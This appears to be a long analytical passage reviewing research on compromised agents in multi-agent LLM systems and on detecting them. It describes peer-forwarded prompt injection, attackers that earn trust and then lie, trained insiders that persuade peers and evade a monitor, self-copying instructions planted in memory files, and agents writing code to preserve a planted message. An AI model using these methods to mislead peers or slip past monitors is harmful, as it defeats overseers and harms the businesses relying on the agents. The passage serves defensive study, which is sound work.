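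Some of the disclosures were arguably reasonable. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire, its manager can't move the gold alone, and an employee asks for the password so they can help. On a framework called AgentScope, GPT and DeepSeek never gave the password at the lowest trust level and always gave it at the two higher ones. On two other frameworks, DeepSeek sometimes gave it even at the lowest level. The researchers counted giving the password as over-disclosure, but a human manager who told it to a trusted employee in a fire would probably have made the right decision.

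Xu and colleagues say that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks. But the success figures they give for Llama, about 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, are the same as its over-disclosure rates. In many scenarios the seeker's task was to get the secret, so the success figures are poor evidence that trust has a separate benefit.

### When agents earn trust

Later experiments let agents form their own opinions of one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams play a series of escape games in which each agent solved one part of a password. Checking another agent's part cost a coin, and an agent that submitted a wrong password died. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies that did not.

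When one teammate was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its checks from 4.9 per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The results with a reliable teammate come from only five runs per model. Nobody told the models to trust the teammate, so the experiment avoids the main problem with Xu and colleagues' design. But it measured how often agents checked a colleague's work, and an agent that stops checking answers might still refuse to hand over salary data.

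*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) looked at repeated negotiations in which one participant was secretly hostile. The agents' trust carried over from game to game and accurately reflected who was cooperative. But without further guidance, these agents did not get significantly better outcomes than agents that ignored trust. If the same is true of disclosure, the payroll agent could come to distrust the records agent and still answer its questions.

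The benchmark in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) connects trust and disclosure more directly. An attacker gathers information about a user, builds trust with the user's agent over several messages, and then tries to get the agent to leak data or lose money. But the attacker is an outsider who can only send messages, so the set-up resembles a scam more than the compromise of an agent that has completed 500 good tasks.

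Prolonged contact may also increase disclosure even without personal trust. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, put 2,533 agents on a simulated social network for 25 days, each with a private profile of the person it worked for. They report a leakage rate of 45.3% for OpenAI models, compared with 19.95% on an earlier test that used single requests. The two tests differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the social setting. Agents were also more likely to leak after seeing a peer do it, by a factor of 8 in one part of the paper and 5.1 in another. Some of that increase may come from the topic, since leakage varied about tenfold between communities. Still, a compromised agent might get its peers to disclose more by disclosing something first.

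Telling agents to trust nobody can also cause problems. In Chen's game, the model that never learned to trust lost every scenario in which teammates failed, mostly because it kept checking and didn't act in time. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) suggests a narrower rule, which is to consider separately who is communicating, what evidence supports their claims, and whether the action is within the permission actually granted. The payroll agent could then keep trusting the records agent about which tasks are finished but still refuse to send it salaries, because a good record doesn't give the records agent permission to see them.

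## How a compromised agent sways its peers

An attacker who controls the records agent can still exploit the payroll agent if it refuses to hand over salaries. The payroll agent might carry out a different harmful request, such as paying an invoice that nobody approved. It might accept a false claim that a fraudulent supplier has passed its checks, and rely on that claim in later work. It might also save the attacker's instruction and repeat it to agents that the records agent never contacts. A model that resists one of these attacks can still be vulnerable to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 almost never acted on an invalid approval in one set of tests, but in another it was about as susceptible to self-copying instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

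### Carrying out a harmful request

Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models with harmful instructions in prompts and documents, and also tested the same models in pairs of agents. The first agent answered a user's questions and could read documents. The second could run commands on a computer, and its only job was to run what the first one requested. The researchers used a document with a hidden instruction to install malicious software. The first agent read the instruction, could not run the command itself, and passed it to the second.

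All 18 models ran the command when a peer asked. Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had refused it when it appeared in a document, and Llama 4 had also refused it in the prompt. The first agent forwarded the command without the urgent wording that had surrounded it in the document, and the second agent still ran it.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their count of 18 vulnerable models makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they called a model vulnerable if the attack worked even once across six prompts, each run up to three times. One prompt did work on every model, so the result doesn't depend on different prompts succeeding with different models. But the second agent's job was to execute requests, so it may have obeyed more because of that job than because it trusted a peer.

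A follow-up test with three of the models supports this. The researchers replaced the second agent's general access to the computer with a tool that could only check whether another machine was responding. A prompt or a document could still trick all three models into misusing this tool, but none misused it for a peer. They picked the network address out of the peer's message and ignored the rest. When the tool was a more flexible program that could also run other commands, all three obeyed the peer again. The limits on the second agent's tools seem to have mattered at least as much as who was asking. Narrow tools would not block every harmful request, though, because an agent that can only issue refunds can still issue one to the attacker.

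*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks in which one agent passed instructions to another succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent test system.

Newer models differ widely in how often they act on false claims. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents claims such as "the expense is approved", along with a proof of who had authorised the action, in this example a payment. The agent could request the action, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. When the claim was false and the proof invalid, Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the action and GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% of trials. Nemotron 3 Super requested it in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%.

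None of these requests led to a payment, because the payment tool checked the proof itself and rejected it. The researchers designed the tool to do this, so the result would be the same for any model. In 257 cases, they showed the agent the true state after the rejection, and it chose a safe step every time.

But a compromised insider may be able to supply a valid proof. The tool can check who approved a payment but not whether the approval was justified. If the records agent can approve expenses alone, its false approval passes. If two of three approvers must sign, the attacker has to compromise a second one. Claude Sonnet 5 requested no improper payments when the attacker controlled too few approvers to produce a valid proof. It requested them in 40% of trials when one compromised approver was enough.

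Proof of authority also made agents more willing to act without making them better at spotting false claims. In a separate set of tasks, Zhu and colleagues added authenticated evidence that someone had delegated authority to the sender. Claude's requests rose by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by similar amounts when it was true. The agents couldn't see the true state, so they couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Stricter approval rules may also keep agents from acting on true claims. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested the payment in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

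An agent's position in a hierarchy may add to its influence. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had one agent send another an unsafe prompt and found that agents with lower status were more likely to comply. The prompts asked for text that a model should refuse to write, such as a dirty joke, so the experiment is weak evidence about payments. Still, the records agent checks the other five agents' work, so they may treat it as a superior.

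### Adopting a false answer

The records agent can also do harm without asking the other agents to act. Suppose the company's six agents discuss whether a new supplier is genuine, and the records agent insists that it is. How far the group moves towards that answer depends on how easily the others are persuaded, how much attention they give the records agent, and who talks to whom.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists devised to describe how people revise their opinions in a group. A belief here is the probability that an agent gives to an answer. In each round, an agent's new belief is a mixture of its starting belief, its current belief and its peers' average belief:

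new belief = *γ* × starting belief + (1 − *γ*)*α* × current belief + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) × peers' average

*γ* measures how strongly the agent holds to its starting belief, and *α* measures how reluctant it is to change its current one. The peers' average weights each peer by its trust weight, which is the share of attention the agent gives to that peer's messages.

With *γ* = 1/3 and *α* = 1/2, each of the three ingredients makes up a third of the new belief. After enough rounds, beliefs stop changing, so the new belief equals the current one. The current belief then drops out of the equation, which leaves the starting belief and the peers' average with half each. The peers' share in this final mixture is the agent's susceptibility, *ψ*:

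*ψ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) / (1 − (1 − *γ*)*α*)

Now add an attacker that never changes its mind. Its belief in the false answer is always 1, while the honest agents all start at 0. Suppose every agent hears every other, and each honest agent gives the attacker a trust weight of *w*. If the honest agents end up with a belief of *x*, their peers' average is *w* + (1 − *w*)*x*, so

*x* = *ψ* × (*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*), which gives *x* = *ψw* / (1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*))

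Averaging over all *N* agents, including the attacker itself, gives the attacker's share of the outcome:

share = 1/*N* + *w*(*N* − 1)*ψ* / [*N*(1 − *ψ*(1 − *w*))]

In a group of six agents with a susceptibility of 0.5, an attacker has a 0.31 share of the influence over the group when each peer gives the other five agents an equal weight of 0.2. If the attacker's good record raises its weight to 0.8, its share rises to 0.54. Abedini and colleagues count a share above one half as taking control, and the attacker passes that threshold at a weight of 0.67.

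They also work out the share for a star-shaped network, in which all messages go through one central agent, the hub. The table compares an attacker in a fully connected group with one at the hub or edge of a star, again with six agents and a susceptibility of 0.5.

| Attacker's position | Share with trust weight 0.2 | Share with trust weight 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All agents connected | 0.31 | 0.54 |
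| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Edge of a star | 0.23 | 0.38 |

At the hub, the attacker gets 0.58 whatever its trust weight, because the outer agents receive messages from no other agent. At the edge, it would stay below 0.5 even if the hub relied on it alone. An agent's position in the network can therefore matter as much as its reputation. If the other five agents receive most of their messages from the records agent and few from one another, lowering its trust score may change little until they have another source.

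These shares slightly overstate the attacker's success with its peers, because they include the attacker's own belief. When the attacker's share is exactly one half, the five honest agents give the false answer an average probability of only 0.4, so a vote among them might still produce the right answer.

In a fully connected group where everyone gets equal attention, the attacker's share of influence falls towards zero as more honest agents join. An attacker at the hub keeps a share of at least *ψ*, however large the group grows. If honest agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs (*γ* = 0), a single agent that never changes its belief eventually converts all of them, even with a small trust weight. Making agents more stubborn prevents this but also makes it harder for honest agents to agree.

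### Whether real models behave this way

Abedini and colleagues tested how well this equation describes the beliefs of language models, which don't use it to calculate them. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported how likely they thought each answer was. Across six models and two sets of questions, the fitted equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in these reports. When the researchers fitted it using only data through round seven, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. Some of those predictions were probably easy, because beliefs had often settled by then.

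The researchers then assigned the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to keep defending it. They counted how many honest agents began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions these agents got right without an attacker. The attacker's success rate averaged 0.65 at a star's hub, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 at a star's edge, which is the order the equation predicts. Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally lowered the success rate, as did making the honest agents more stubborn and persuasive, although one small model, Ministral 3 14B, remained highly vulnerable.

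The equation takes trust weights as given. If models are left to judge their peers for themselves, a good record may not raise those weights much. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models use their past interactions with a peer poorly and respond more to superficial cues in the current conversation. They also rely too much on peers' opinions, even when those contradict what the model knows. A confident new agent might therefore be nearly as convincing as one with a long, good record. A company that wants track records to count would have to show them to its agents, as Abedini and colleagues did next.

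### Earning trust and then lying

In this experiment, each agent first answered ten warm-up questions. The system's owner knew the correct answers and squared each agent's accuracy to get its trust weight, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. The weights then stayed fixed. During the main discussions, every message carried its sender's weight, and the prompt told agents to treat these weights as their main guide, ahead of a simple majority.

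An ordinary attacker lied from the warm-up onward, so it got a low weight and had little success. A patient attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and began to lie only afterward. In a final version, the owner kept checking after the warm-up by scoring a random 20% of the main questions and adjusting the weights each time.

| Model | No trust system | Warm-up only, ordinary attacker | Warm-up only, patient attacker | Warm-up and random checks, patient attacker |
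|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The patient attacker succeeded far more often with the fixed trust weights than an attacker did with no trust system. The success rate rose from 0.09 to 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.19 to 0.83 with GPT-5 mini. Random checks cut the higher rates to 0.15 and 0.35, but three of the five models still did worse with both the warm-up and the random checks than with no trust system.

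The weights alone may not explain a rate of 0.95. If the honest agents got 80% of the warm-up questions right, four of them would have a combined weight of 2.56, against 1 for an attacker with a perfect score. An agent that heard from all five and added up their weights, as the prompt instructed, would have sided with the honest agents. Either the honest agents did much worse in the warm-up, or the models tended to follow whichever peer ranked highest.

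The patient attacker knew exactly when the warm-up ended, which Abedini and colleagues call a worst case. The result is therefore less relevant to a sleeper that has to guess when its probation is over. Knowing the timing matters less in a takeover, because the records agent has already earned its trust honestly. Whoever takes it over at task 501 gets its high weight without needing to know how the company assigned it.

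Other features of the experiment probably made the trust system look more dangerous than it would be in practice. For example, the researchers told agents to follow the weights, and a high weight might have had less effect without that instruction.

The random checks were tested under favourable conditions. The questions were multiple choice and the owner had an answer key, but nobody has an answer key for whether a new supplier is genuine. The attacker also lied on every question, so it could expect a check within about five lies. If the records agent lied only once, about one important payment, the checks would have an 80% chance of missing it.

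### Insiders trained to persuade

The attackers in these experiments followed written instructions to be stubborn. A real attacker could instead train a model to persuade a particular group of agents. In May 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues tried this with a simple game in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*. Three honest agents, all running GPT-4o, started at random points on a line numbered 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to gather at one point, while an insider tried to keep them apart.

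The honest agents gathered in 95% of games with no attacker, 86% with an insider that had been instructed to disrupt them but not trained to, and 83% with a trained insider. With 500 games for each insider, the gap between the two could be due to chance. In one of the ten mixes of personalities that the researchers gave the honest agents, they gathered more often with the trained insider (96%) than with no attacker (82%). The trained insider chose only which position to announce, and a fixed template supplied the words.

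In November, several of the same researchers published a much stronger version that also learned what to write. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate the honest agents, using logs of their past discussions. The insider then practised on this model, which let it try many arguments without alerting the real group. Before sending each message in a debate, the insider drafted several and chose the one that the model predicted would work best.

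The main test was a debate over difficult multiple-choice questions between three honest agents and one insider. Without an attack, the honest agents' final answers were right 68.9% of the time. The trained insider cut this to 25.4%, while the strongest earlier attack cut it to 42.8%. Without the training or the drafting step, the same model cut it only to 61.0%. The insider had about 4 billion parameters, against 9 billion for each honest agent, so it did not need to be more capable than its targets.

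The compromised agent learned to present plausible-looking derivations, assert its answer confidently, and claim that the group had already agreed. Another model, acting as a monitor, identified it in only 13.0% of debates. In debates with no attack, the monitor still named an agent as compromised 20.5% of the time.

Training the insider took about 3,000 logged debates and a similar number of live ones. A long-serving agent is more useful to an attacker here than a new one because its stored conversations may show how each colleague responds to different arguments. A thief could use the records agent's credentials immediately, and its message history could also make the compromised agent more persuasive.

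Ju and colleagues compared four defences. Three filtered or discounted the messages that honest agents received. The fourth, adversarial training, changed the honest agents themselves. The researchers collected attacks from an earlier version of the insider and trained the honest agents to prefer the answers they had given when nobody was attacking them.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
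|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.689 | 0.254 |
| W-MSR, a numerical filter | 0.684 | 0.461 |
| SAC, a filter on messages' meaning | 0.683 | 0.368 |
| CP-WBFT, weighting by confidence | 0.679 | 0.323 |
| Adversarial training | 0.713 | 0.688 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.254 to 0.688, almost what it was with no attack and no defence. It also raised accuracy from 0.428 to 0.681 against the strongest earlier attack, which the honest agents had not trained on. Accuracy without an attack went up slightly, which suggests that training agents to stick to their answers did not make them ignore good arguments.

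The defence had an advantage because the researchers did not retrain the insider against the newly trained agents, as a persistent attacker presumably would. The defence also requires a company to train its agents' model, which may not be possible if it rents the model from a vendor.

The trained insider cut the honest agents' success rate in the gathering game from 45.8% to 14.0%, but it had less effect when it could talk to fewer of them. It was ineffective when it could talk to only one, either at the end of a chain or at the edge of a star network with a stubborn hub agent. It also failed against agents running Gemma 3 12B, one of the six other models tested. The records agent would be in a comparatively strong position because it can talk to all five of its peers.

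### Passing an instruction on

A compromised agent that can reach only a few peers might still affect the rest if those peers repeat its instructions. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the Morris II project showed that prompts could copy themselves through AI applications, and another project, Prompt Infection, showed that they could spread directly between agents. Cascading attacks, which turn the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system, succeeded 28% of the time in the six-agent system from *Beyond Single-Model Injection*.

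In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how well this kind of spread continues over many steps. Each agent had a file of standing instructions that it read at the start of every session, and the researchers planted an instruction in one agent's file. That agent then exchanged messages with a fresh agent that had no task and no history with it. After the session, the system cleared both agents' conversations but kept their files. If the fresh agent had saved the instruction to its own file, it then met another fresh agent, and so on.

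The instructions were to plant an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, and infection rates stayed roughly constant after the first few steps. The researchers had another model revise the wording over many generations and kept the versions that spread best, so the results show what a determined attacker might achieve. Ordinary malicious messages would probably spread less.

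Agents spread the instruction more often when they saved it in the file of standing instructions. They saved it there 88% of the time, and those agents infected the next one in 55% of meetings. When agents saved it in some other file, the rate fell to 17%, mainly because they failed to bring it up at the next meeting. Together, these figures give an infection rate of about 50% per meeting. An instruction tends to spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than about two new agents (1 divided by the infection rate). *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* similarly found that the place where saved text enters a model's context determines whether an attacker can exploit it.

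Susceptibility also varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even the first agent deleted the planted instruction and warned its partner about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so capable models are not always safer.

Of the instructions the researchers tried to evolve, the one to steal secrets is most like the theft of a customer database. It never spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents despite repeated attempts, but it had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

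Broader goals were harder to preserve than specific instructions because agents reworded them. In one chain, a message about American dominance kept spreading but gradually turned into one about depending on a particular kind of computer. The versions that lasted included an instruction for each agent to copy the text exactly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a team of six agents working on shared software, a setting closer to the example company. One agent started out infected and could only send messages. When it could message everyone, the belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When it could message only one teammate, few others adopted any of the ideas tested, because that teammate usually failed to pass them on. Some infected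 Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and wrote programs to keep the message in place. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost totally immune to them. The warning still worked when researchers evolved new messages specifically to defeat it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the self-spreading instruction, so the protection could spread as well. Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass an instruction on, often because their tasks distracted them.

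An attacker's message seems harder to spread outside the laboratory. The researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and could not evolve a message that spread there through posts alone. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no evidence that any were very successful. Agents were more suspicious of messages they believed came from social media, and other posts diluted the attacker's message.

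A colleague with a good record would probably face less suspicion than a stranger on social media. None of these experiments tested that directly, since the agents in the chain had never met and those in the software team had no shared history. The warning might also protect the company less than these results suggest, because it tells agents to look for ideas that come with a request to pass them on, and the records agent can ask for approval of one refund without making such a request.

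## Detecting that a trusted agent has changed

The records agent's work may get worse after a takeover, and the company could notice that even if the agent's messages don't look suspicious. The agent's trust score is a poor guide because it averages results from before and after the takeover. Noticing the decline is a problem that statisticians call change detection. Results arrive one at a time, their pattern shifts at an unknown moment, and the company has to spot the shift quickly without raising too many false alarms.

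### The cumulative-sum test

The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total that rises with results typical of a changed agent and falls with results typical of a sound one. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives a form of the test that resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

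Suppose a sound agent fails 2% of its audits and the company wants to detect a jump to 20%. Each result changes the total by the natural logarithm of its probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old one:

- failure: ln(0.20/0.02) = +2.30
- pass: ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.20

A sound agent fails about one audit in 50. The failure adds 2.30 to its total, and the 49 passes are more than enough to bring the total back to zero. An agent that fails 20% of the time has about one failure and four passes in every five audits, so its total rises by about 1.5 over those five.

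If the threshold is 9.21, which is ln(10,000), four failures in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. This is true whether the agent passed 5 audits beforehand or 500, because the total can't go below zero, so an agent can't build up credit the way it can under the equal-weight score.

### How long detection takes

How quickly a company can detect a change depends on how many false alarms it will accept and how much the agent's new behaviour differs from the old. The frequency of false alarms is usually expressed as the average run between them, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the average number of observations before a test raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

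The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each new result provides once the change has happened. For results that can only be a pass or a failure, *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the old failure rate and *q* the new one. For a jump from 2% to 20%, *D* is 0.298, which is also the average rise in the CUSUM total per audit. The approximate limit on speed is then

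delay in audited actions ≈ ln(average run between false alarms) / *D*

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) traces this result to a 1971 paper by the statistician Gary Lorden. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and explains it in terms of collecting evidence. The numerator is the evidence needed before raising an alarm, and *D* is the amount each observation supplies.

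The table shows the result for one false alarm per 10,000 audited actions.

| New failure rate | *D* | Delay if the company audits every action | Delay if it audits a tenth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.298 | 31 actions | 310 actions |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 4,150 actions | 41,500 actions |

At 200 actions a day, 310 actions take about a day and a half, and 41,500 take nearly seven months. The smaller change is hard to detect because it adds only one failure per 100 audits.

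These delays are not strict minimums, because the formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. With a threshold of 9.21, CUSUM raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 audits. If the company lowered the threshold to allow an average of one, the average delay would be about 20 audited actions for the jump to 20% and about 1,000 for the rise to 3%, according to standard approximations. If the company audited a tenth of the agent's actions, an agent that fails 3% of the time could still work for about 50 days before the alarm.

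The company also has to choose which change to look for. If it sets up the test for a jump to 20%, the total tends to fall whenever the failure rate is below about 8%, so only a chance cluster of failures triggers the alarm. At a 3% failure rate, an alarm would probably take more than 10,000 audited actions. *Beyond boundaries* describes versions of CUSUM that estimate the new behaviour from the data, so the company doesn't have to guess the new rate, but the limit on detection speed still applies.

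If a patient attacker keeps the agent's audited work as good as before and steals data outside it, *D* is zero and auditing that work cannot reveal the change. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies the related problem of an adversary who tries to stay hidden.

The test is also poorly suited to catching a single large theft. An audit of one action in ten would usually miss it, as would the random checks on peers' answers. Even if an auditor catches it, one failure adds only 2.30 to the total. CUSUM suits harm that builds up over many actions, so a company needs a separate rule for failures serious enough to justify stopping an agent immediately.

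### Why most alarms are false

A company with 1,000 agents, each taking 200 audited actions a day, would get 20 false alarms daily even if only one action in 10,000 triggered one. In a 2000 paper, Stefan Axelsson argued that false alarms are the main limit on systems that detect computer break-ins, because real attacks are a tiny share of what those systems examine.

Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised, and a detector catches 95% of compromised agents but also flags 2% of honest ones. Among 100,000 agents, it would flag 95 of the 100 compromised agents and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged agents, or about 4.5%, would be compromised.

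Catching every compromised agent would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A detector's catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful its alarms will be.

Repeating the check can help. If the detector's errors are independent, an agent flagged twice has a 69% chance of being compromised, and one flagged three times has a 99% chance. But the errors often aren't independent. An honest agent with an unusual job may look odd every time for the same reason.

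Some detectors accept false alarms on purpose. *PropGuard* (2026) uses a language model to trace how a malicious influence spreads from agent to agent, and its instructions treat missing a compromised agent as worse than flagging a sound one. That makes sense after the company has confirmed one compromise, because any agent that received messages from the attacker has a much higher than 1 in 1,000 chance of being affected. If the company applied the same preference to every agent every day, it would probably get more false alarms than its staff could investigate.

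### Scoring each message

Researchers have also built detectors for language-model agents. The most relevant questions for the records agent are whether they tested each detector on an agent with a long honest history, and whether the bad messages were obvious from their content.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced A-Trust, which judges messages using a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the model's processing. A separate model reads each message along with the task and the earlier conversation. Simple classifiers then use its attention weights to estimate whether the message is inaccurate, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The researchers trained one classifier for each fault, using a collection of more than 20,000 messages. When the accuracy score is borderline, A-Trust checks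 the facts with a Google search.

Across four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of clean ones. Directly asking a language model to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones.

He and colleagues also tested a rule that removes an agent when more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries have been flagged. The rule removed every attacker and no honest agents. It has an advantage over the equal-weight score because 500 old passes stop counting after 20 new queries. But it works best against attackers who misbehave almost constantly. If A-Trust catches 85% of bad messages and flags 8% of good ones, an agent that lies in half its messages will have about 47% of them flagged and will usually stay in the system.

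None of the attackers had a long honest history. In an appendix, He and colleagues argue that even a short burst of bad messages would expose an agent that builds trust before attacking. They didn't test this claim, and their removal rule seems to contradict it. If the records agent sent bad messages for ten queries and then went back to normal, those queries would fill only half the window. A-Trust might still block the individual messages.

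The attacks also left visible signs, such as factual errors or refusals to do the task. But a request for the payroll agent's salary file can be accurate, logical, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written. Skilled attackers can hide even false claims from a detector that relies on content. A language-model monitor flagged the strongest earlier attacker in 59% of debates, but caught Ju and colleagues' trained insider in only 13%.

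### Comparing agents with their peers

*G-Safeguard* and *BlindGuard* also use information about who sends messages to whom. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent a conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links between them. They trained a neural network on conversations with labelled attackers. After each round, the network estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised, and the system cuts the outgoing links of the riskiest ones.

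G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy in a role-playing test. In a system of 65 agents, it cut the share of agents behaving maliciously or giving wrong answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

A company rarely has labelled examples of attacks on its own agents. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its detector only on normal conversations, adding random noise to some of the data to stand in for attacks. The detector gives an agent a higher risk score the less its output resembles the other agents' output in the same round.

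Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random compromised agent a higher risk score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 50%. BlindGuard's AUC ranged from 60% to 94%, while G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks, reached 94% to 100%. But G-Safeguard did worse than BlindGuard on an unfamiliar attack. A version trained on prompt injection scored 60% to 64% against poisoned memory, compared with 73% to 79% for BlindGuard.

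Each of Miao and colleagues' tests had exactly three compromised agents, and the system always picked the three agents with the highest risk scores. The results therefore don't show how often it would raise an alarm when no agent was compromised. With the same setting, the example company would lose three of its six agents even if none were compromised.

BlindGuard also has no record of how an agent used to behave. The records agent is the only one that checks the others' work, so its messages probably look different from theirs even when it has not been compromised. In both projects, the attackers were hostile from the first round, and many openly argued for wrong answers.

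*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) independently tests both detectors, though on ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. It compares 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions by agents solving puzzles modelled on escape rooms. About 20% of the actions were wrong. G-Safeguard, trained on labelled mistakes, had an AUC of 83%, while XGBoost, a general-purpose method, had 88%. BlindGuard had 42%, which is worse than guessing.

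BlindGuard's result is a bad sign for detecting a takeover that shows only as poorer work. It doesn't contradict BlindGuard's success against attackers, since a mistake in a puzzle may look nothing like an attack. The best method trained solely on correct actions reached 70%. On average, the methods caught 29% of the first mistakes in a chain of errors, compared with 47% of those in the middle. A company might therefore notice the agents that a compromised agent has misled before it notices the compromised agent itself.

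### Reading a model's internal activity

A detector can also examine a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents AcMAS, which averages the activations from runs known to be normal. It then measures how far the activations for each new response are from that average and flags the agent if the distance is too large.

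The researchers designed their attacks to look harmless. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. AcMAS scored 0.93 to 0.95, against 0.69 to 0.74 for G-Safeguard and 0.54 to 0.58 for BlindGuard. When agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, AcMAS stayed above 0.9 while G-Safeguard fell to between 0.41 and 0.46.

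Some of the attacks were less subtle than intended. One poisoned memory claims that Groundhog Day falls on March 15 in an alternate universe. In the published prompts for the memory attacks, only the attackers are instructed to convince other agents of their answer. AcMAS may have partly detected this difference in instructions, because the activations it uses reflect everything the agent has read. A compromised records agent might keep the same instructions, so there would be no such difference to detect.

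AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest behaviour. That was tolerable in experiments where up to 40% of the agents were compromised. But if only 1 agent in 1,000 were compromised, only about 1.9% of the alarms from a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct. Like the methods for finding hidden triggers, AcMAS needs access to the model's internals.

| Detector | What it reads | What it compares an agent with | Long honest history before the attack? | Bad content obvious? |
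|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | Attention to each message | Examples of good and faulty messages | No | Often |
| G-Safeguard | Messages and who sent them to whom | Labelled attackers and honest agents | No | Often |
| BlindGuard | Messages and who sent them to whom | Its peers in the same round | No | Often |
| AcMAS | The model's activations | An average of normal runs | No | Sometimes |

### When honest work changes

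Any test for change needs a baseline, a description of normal behaviour to compare with. An agent can depart from its baseline because someone has taken it over or because its job has changed. If the records agent starts handling harder cases and its honest failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, the CUSUM test described above will raise an alarm within 200 audited actions on average.

Xu, Tan and colleagues measured a similar problem with AcMAS. They built a baseline from 100 normal runs on common-sense questions, then moved the agents to using tools in one test and answering questions from stored text in the other. They gradually added normal runs from the new work to the baseline.

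| Normal runs added from the new work | Honest behaviour flagged, tool tasks | Honest behaviour flagged, stored-text questions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first, AcMAS flagged all the honest behaviour in both tests. The false-alarm rate dropped below 20% after 100 new runs in one test and 200 in the other. Discarding the old baseline is quicker, and Xu, Tan and colleagues say 50 to 100 new runs are then enough.

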